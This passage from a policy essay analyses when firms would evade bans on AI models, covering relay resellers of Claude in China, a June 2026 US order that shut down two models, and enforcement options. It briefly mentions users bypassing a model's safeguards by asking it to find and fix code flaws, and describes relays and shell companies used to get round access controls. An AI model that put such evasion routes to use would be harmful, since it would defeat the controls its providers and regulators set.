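Many people and businesses used unlicensed software for a very small saving, but this doesn't contradict the rows on criminal law, because the penalty was rarely enforced. A small firm with a 0.07% chance of being caught, as in the Hong Kong example, and friction of $2,000 would break even at a gap of just 0.4%, even if being caught cost it $3 million. A ban on open-weight models might be similar, because a firm that has the hardware can run a downloaded model cheaply and almost invisibly.

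The procurement rows also apply only when the firm decides as a whole. An employee acting alone needs a far larger gap, like the analyst's 67% in the Pentagon example.

### How much cheaper a forbidden model must be

Now suppose the two models are equally good but the forbidden one is cheaper, and each firm spends 5% of the value of its work on permitted models, which is $50,000 for the small firm and $5 million for the large one. With a 50% chance of losing its accounts, the small firm faces $20,000 in costs, so it needs a model that is 40% cheaper. The large firm faces $1 million in costs, so it needs one that is 20% cheaper.

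At a 10% chance of being caught, no discount would make it worthwhile for either contractor to break the ban. The costs of breaking it are $65,000 for the small contractor and $20.5 million for the large one, so both would lose money even if the forbidden model were free.

The exceptions are companies that spend far more on models, such as startups that sell AI products. If the small contractor's model bill were $1 million, it would break even if the banned model were only 6.5% cheaper. Its customers might still notice the change of model, which would increase the friction and the chance of being caught.

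### Whether firms calculate at all

Perhaps most firms obey rules because they are rules, or to protect their reputation, and never weigh what they would gain or lose by breaking them. There is good evidence for this. Western-owned firms in Türkiye gave up lawful sales. Many OpenRouter customers passed up large lawful savings in 2025 by not switching models, and a firm that won't switch to save money lawfully is unlikely to break a contract to save the same amount. Some of these customers may have switched since, judging by Taboga's later figures.

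The ranges above are therefore closer to minimums than to typical thresholds. If a large firm's reluctance were worth 5% of its work, its break-even gap under a provider's terms would rise from 1% to 6%, more than a half-year lead provides.

Penalties still influence firms that care about more than money. Indian refiners bought less Russian oil after the United States raised the risk of sanctions, even though the discount on it had grown. Users seem to have little reluctance to break a ban that their own government does not support, as with Claude in China.

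### Whether the cases exaggerate evasion

Journalists report evasion, such as ByteDance's Claude subscriptions, but not compliance, such as a Chinese bank using Qwen, so the cases may make evasion look more common and easier than it is. If evasion is harder than it looks, the friction estimates are too low. If friction for the small firm were $60,000 instead of $15,000, its break-even gap under a provider's terms would be 6.5%, and a half-year lead would not be enough to make evasion worthwhile.

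Customs records, Windows licence checks and collections of preprints are better evidence because they include people who complied. Researchers found evasion in all of them, but the amounts varied widely, and they probably chose these subjects because they expected to find some. News reports have the opposite bias, because successful evaders stay out of them. The ranking of the three bans is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how many firms break each one.

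### Whether reliance matters more than the lead

Firms may break a ban because they depend on a model, even if it is no longer the best. Demirer and colleagues found that most Azure customers who used several models relied on one for more than 90% of their use. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one on OpenRouter and barely affected the use of other developers' models. Its users seem to have cared more about having the latest and best Claude model than about having the best model from any developer.

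Other evidence suggests this loyalty has limits. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025. In the six days after the discounts on Terra and Luna ended, only 32% of the customers who had used them during the offer used them again. Total daily use was still 38% higher than during the offer, so the customers who returned included heavy users.

The formula can account for reliance by including the cost of replacing the banned model. Suppose replacement would cost the small contractor $50,000. At a 10% chance of being caught, evasion costs the contractor $65,000 in the first year but avoids the $50,000 replacement cost, so the break-even gap falls from 6.5% to 1.5%. If replacement would cost $70,000, the contractor would gain by keeping the banned model for that year even if the permitted one were equally good.

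The objection therefore holds for firms that already use a model when the ban takes effect, while the ranges apply to firms deciding whether to start.

### If the gap widens or closes

Forecasts in late 2026 suggested a wider gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could trail by up to nine months, and Moonshot's forecast of slower releases implied a delay of perhaps a year. The table uses the costs assumed above to show the highest yearly chance of being caught at which evasion would still be worthwhile.

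| Lead | Value of the lead | Procurement rule, small | Procurement rule, large | Criminal law, small | Criminal law, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 1% | 0.75% | Never pays | Never pays |
| 6 months | 4% | 5% | 1.75% | Never pays | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 8% | 13% | 3.75% | 1% | 0.6% |

If the lead doubled from six months to a year, small contractors would be tempted first. Evasion would be profitable for them as long as the chance of being caught was no more than about 13%, whereas the threshold for large contractors would be under 4%. Serious criminal enforcement would still deter both. When the ban is in a provider's terms, a six-month lead already covers what it would cost most unscrupulous firms to break them, so a longer lead would mainly attract firms that are reluctant to break rules or worried about their data.

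A three-month lead would be worth roughly as much to the small firm as breaking a provider's terms would cost it, so fewer small firms would start using the forbidden model at full price. Relay customers would have less reason to stop using it, because they also get a discount.

The first half of 2026 provides partial evidence against the simplest version of the estimate, in which the lead alone determines evasion. The American lead averaged 10–15% over the previous year and fell to 6% in June, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures that ChinaTechNews.com reported in July. On that estimate, Chinese demand for Claude should have weakened, but the relay trade grew rapidly during 2026. The percentages may have understated Claude's lead in programming, and discounts surely helped. Models were also taking over longer tasks, which raises V, the value of the work they are used for. If V doubles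 while the lead halves, the gain from breaking the ban stays the same. Evasion could therefore keep growing for some time after Chinese models begin to catch up.

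## What this means for enforcing limits on AI models

Governments and AI companies can enforce a ban on a model at the provider, the cloud company, the middleman or the organisation that uses the model. The choice determines which part of the break-even formula changes. Providers and cloud companies mostly raise friction (F), though a provider can also remove the gain (V × g) by switching the model off. Arresting middlemen makes access scarcer and less reliable. Only an employer or a government with power over the user can raise the expected penalty (p × L) by much.

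### Providers and the June 2026 order

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two models have the same underlying abilities, but Fable has extra safeguards for general use, while Anthropic offers Mythos only to selected customers. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the department sent the letter.

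The order applied to foreigners in the United States and abroad, including those on Anthropic's own staff (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). American citizens could still lawfully use both models. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user (The Hacker News, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*). The company therefore switched both models off for everyone that evening. Older Claude models stayed available.

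During the 18-day shutdown, nobody could gain anything by evading the ban, because even relays had no Fable 5 to sell. The shutdown worked without any threat of punishment, but it also cut off every American customer the order allowed to use the models.

In late June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the order on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day. A provider can check customers against a list of a hundred organisations far more easily than it can check the nationality of millions of users, so licensing made the ban both easier to enforce and less burdensome.

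The government feared that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It also said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. If Anthropic is right, anyone could lawfully get this ability elsewhere, and the shutdown removed little danger. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, and the government's letter gave no details that would help outsiders judge the claim.

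No developer could switch off an open-weight model in this way once people had downloaded it.

Providers usually keep the service running and close the accounts of people who break the rules. This makes breaking the rules only slightly harder. 안 (2026), in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, a newspaper column on the relay trade, describes businesses that replace a closed account within 24 hours. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can find and stop attempts to bypass the safeguards. This makes detection more likely but annoys customers who want their data deleted sooner.

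### Cloud companies

Cloud companies matter to enforcement because they resell Claude and rent out the servers that relays run on. IANS reports that as American companies tightened their controls, resellers set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon Web Services. A cloud company can make this harder by checking who owns a new customer. Nobody has published evidence on whether such checks have reduced Chinese use of Claude.

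Ownership checks may add little to what the final user pays. If a convincing shell company costs a reseller $50,000 and serves 5,000 customers, it adds $10 per customer. The checks would do more to stop a firm that wants access only for its own staff, because that firm would have to pay the whole $50,000.

Blocking the relays' servers has similar limits. Team Cymru gave AI providers the addresses of the relays it had found, according to Markovic. But most of these relays run free software that other developers have copied more than 8,000 times, so a replacement is easy to set up. Seven of the 26 businesses that sponsor the main program sell residential proxies, which send traffic through home internet connections. A provider that blocked those connections would risk blocking ordinary households.

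The best evidence that controls on cloud companies can work is that chip rents in China rose after the American rule of November 2026. But data centres with thousands of chips are much easier to find than relays, so a similar rule for access to models would probably have a weaker effect.

### Chinese action against relays

In May 2026 a relay operator in Shanghai, who uses the name Guapi online, announced that he was closing his business. Police had held him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to AI models, according to China Newsweek's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026). He was out on bail and expected a conviction. His punishment also cost his customers money, because he had given up his earnings and still owed a fine, so he could not refund their prepaid balances.

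Other operators closed when they heard the news. On June 8 the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, published a warning that some relays leaked or sold users' data, passed off weak models as better ones or planted malicious code (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*; translated by the newsletter Sinocism). Users who believed this would expect more friction, even if they didn't fear the police. The warning had some basis, since a research group that tested more than 400 relays found nine that inserted malicious code.

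Starting a relay also became harder. An operator could once open one for 2,000 to 5,000 yuan ($280 to $700). After the arrest, one operator's suppliers began demanding an internet business licence, which requires a registered company with at least a million yuan in capital. Even a licensed relay cannot lawfully sell Claude or GPT in mainland China, according to Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai. She expects prison terms of three to seven years for operators who get round a provider's technical protections and have over 10,000 users and monthly sales of 500,000 yuan.

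People in the trade roughly estimated that 60–70% of the relays that could be found online disappeared within three months, according to *AI中转站的生死一梦* (2026), a column on the Chinese technology site TMTPost. But relays close all the time. The column also mentions a security team that rechecked a group of relays after six months and found over 70% of their web addresses dead. At a steady rate, about 45% would have been dead after three months. If the two groups were similar, the crackdown may explain only 15 to 25 percentage points of the losses. Many of the missing relays probably reopened under new names.

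The trade survived the crackdown. Team Cymru recorded heavy relay traffic in late August, and in October The Information found six sellers in one Beijing office building. *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (Chainalysis, 2026) still described an active market in November, though Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency and benefits from interest in the subject. Nobody has counted relays by the same method before and after the crackdown.

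It is unknown how prices changed after the crackdown. Before it, some relays charged as little as 3% of the official price. One operator expected the licensed service he was building to cost more than the cheapest relays. Reports in October gave a price of about 10% of the official one, but 안 took that figure from Qian's survey in May, so it doesn't show what relays charged after the arrest.

The Chinese government was not trying to enforce Anthropic's ban. According to 안's summary of The Information's reporting, the authorities had mostly tolerated Chinese AI companies' use of American models. In September the internet regulator called in all seven companies that Anthropic had accused of distillation, then narrowed its investigation to DeepSeek and Moonshot. Officials visited both and questioned staff, but had not decided on a penalty. 안 discloses a business tie to MiniMax, another of the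 seven.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their own users' requests to Claude, including police data and footage from cameras outside military sites. 안 argues that this flow of sensitive data to the United States alarmed the regulator. Two weeks earlier, China's commerce ministry had defended distillation itself as common practice. A Chinese company that uses Claude without exposing such data may therefore face little more risk from its own government than before.

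### Organisations that use the model

A ban is easiest to enforce through the employer, which has far more power over its staff than an AI provider has over its users, as the Pentagon's ban on Claude suggests. This works only if the employer wants to comply. ByteDance paid for its engineers' Claude subscriptions, so Anthropic could not rely on it to keep them off Claude. A severe law does not help much either if nobody enforces it, as Hong Kong found with unlicensed software.

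Rules based on nationality are especially awkward for employers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the June order, advises AI developers and their customers to consider controls that establish each user's identity and nationality. A company with staff from twenty countries might find it simpler to withdraw the model from all of them, as Anthropic did with its users.

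### Penalties, detection and better substitutes

For a firm that weighs only the average loss, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of being caught, but in practice there are different limits on how far each can be raised. The table uses the earlier assumptions for a small firm with $1 million of work a year, for which a model half a year ahead is worth $40,000. The last three columns show how far each factor would have to change, with the others held constant, before evasion stopped paying.

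| Ban | Cost of evading now | Loss if caught | Yearly chance of being caught | Lead of the banned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's terms | $20,000 | From $10,000 to $50,000 | Even 100% is not enough | From 6 months to 3 |
| Procurement rule | $20,000 | From $500,000 to $2.5 million | From 1% to 5% | From 6 months to 3 |
| Rarely enforced criminal ban on a downloaded model | $4,100 | From $3 million to $54 million | From 0.07% to 1.3% | From 6 months to under 3 weeks |

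A firm worth $1 million cannot lose $2.5 million, so raising the fine that far would not deter it, but making the owners personally liable might. More inspections avoid this problem, but they cost money, and the enforcer can inspect only people it has power over.

A provider can't fine anyone in China, but it can close accounts repeatedly. If each closure costs the small firm $10,000 of work, three closures a year would raise its total cost to $45,000, more than the model is worth to it. Closures would work better against firms with their own accounts than against relay customers, who share the losses with everyone else on the relay.

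Halving the banned model's lead over a permitted substitute deters the small firm as much as a fivefold increase in the penalty, whether the ban comes from a provider's terms or a procurement rule. It also works on firms that nobody can detect or punish, as the return of Nvidia's H20 chip to China suggests. But a permitted substitute gives away some of what the ban was meant to withhold. A government that wants to keep China's AI industry behind would defeat that purpose by offering it a nearly equal model.

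Licensing avoids some of this by giving the model only to users who have a good reason to want it and accept supervision. The users with the most to gain can then apply for access instead of evading the ban, as Pentagon offices could when they had no alternative to Claude. Users the government would never approve still have no legal way to get the model, and they may include the ones it worries about most.

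### Whether a leaky ban is worth having

Supporters of imperfect bans argue that even a ban people can evade reduces and delays use. Ukraine's block on VKontakte, for example, cut posting sharply even though few users left at first. Many chips have got past chip controls, yet Moonshot still expects its releases to slow down if it loses access to foreign computing power. A delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it, for instance to fix software flaws before attackers get a model that can find them.

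Critics, including Qian, reply that a ban that people can get around moves them to relays, where providers can't see who is misusing a model. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, points to the 1990s, when the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption, and says such limits on software have generally failed. The comparison fits open-weight models better than Claude, because people could copy encryption software and run it themselves, as they can with open-weight models but not with Claude.

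Whether a ban reduces misuse depends on how many dangerous users it keeps out and how much harder it makes catching the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people would misuse a model. With open access, the provider catches 80 of them and 20 succeed. With a ban, some still reach the model through relays, where the provider catches only a quarter of them. The ban helps if 20 people get through, because 15 succeed, but it makes things worse if 40 get through, because 30 succeed. With these numbers, the ban reduces misuse only if it keeps out more than 73 of the 100.

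People who intend serious harm are probably more determined than the average programmer, which supports the critics' argument. But even if access were lawful, some would use a relay or a stolen account, so the provider would catch fewer than 80% of them. Nobody has published either detection rate for Claude, so the dispute remains open.

### When a few evaders matter

The average reduction in use is a good measure of success when the harm grows steadily with use. If a government wants to stop its agencies from sending data to Chinese servers, a ban that stops 99% of the traffic achieves nearly all of that goal. A ban meant to prevent a rare catastrophe needs a stricter test.

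Suppose 10,000 organisations would use a dangerous model, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster with it. Without a ban, a disaster is almost certain within the year. If a ban stops 99% of them, 100 organisations remain, and the chance of a disaster that year is still about 10%. To reduce it to 1%, the ban must stop 99.9%. The remaining organisations may also be more dangerous than average, since those with the most to gain from a forbidden ability are the most likely to break the ban.

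Distillation makes the problem worse because one lab can copy a banned model's dangerous abilities into an open-weight model, which everyone else can then use without breaking the original ban. A provider that shuts out thousands of ordinary firms but misses that lab has failed to contain those abilities.

The estimated break-even gaps are therefore a poor guide for a safety ban. They suggest when a typical firm would be tempted to break a ban, but a safety ban has to stop the firm with the lowest costs and the most to gain. A complete shutdown comes closest to doing that, but the government can hardly repeat it every time someone finds a weakness. Anthropic believes no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards.

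A more practical approach is to separate the dangerous abilities from the useful ones. Fable can do most of what Mythos can, so ordinary customers with access to Fable have little reason to seek out Mythos. The provider can then concentrate its checks on the much smaller group who want the abilities blocked in Fable. However, Fable still contains those abilities, so anyone who defeats its safeguards can use them without Mythos.

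The timing of a safety ban also affects how many people will try to evade it. Users of blocked websites were most eager to get round a block when they had just lost something they used every day. A government that stops a model before release avoids creating that demand. Bove reports that Anthropic agreed, in the settlement after the June order, to let federal authorities test its leading models before release. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is, which could help officials decide whether a weakness justifies withdrawing a model.

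### Rules that bind only some countries

If only some countries adopt a rule, users can often get round it lawfully by buying from the others. After the 2022 sanctions, Russian buyers relied more on brands from neutral countries than on Western goods sold through middlemen. If an AI rule bound only American developers, users might similarly turn to Chinese models more than to smuggled American ones.

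The temptation to break a limit would grow with time. If the United States and its allies barred their firms from using any model more capable than today's best, firms would at first gain nothing by breaking the rule, because Chinese models start half a year behind. If Chinese developers kept improving at their present rate, their models would catch up with the limit after six months and be six months ahead of it after a year. By the earlier estimates, that lead would be enough to tempt a small government contractor if its yearly chance of being caught was below 5%. Chinese models may improve more slowly than this, because their developers would have no new American models to distil.

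A rule would therefore be much easier to maintain for a short time than for a long one. The June order lasted 18 days, about a tenth of the American lead, so foreign developers had little time to take advantage of it.

Countries that aren't party to a rule may still help enforce it if they have their own reasons. China's police and regulators acted against relays and distillers to protect data security, which made Claude somewhat harder to get. A government that wanted China's help limiting dangerous models would probably do better to appeal to a risk China also fears, such as cyberattacks on Chinese networks, than to ask it to enforce an American company's terms of service.
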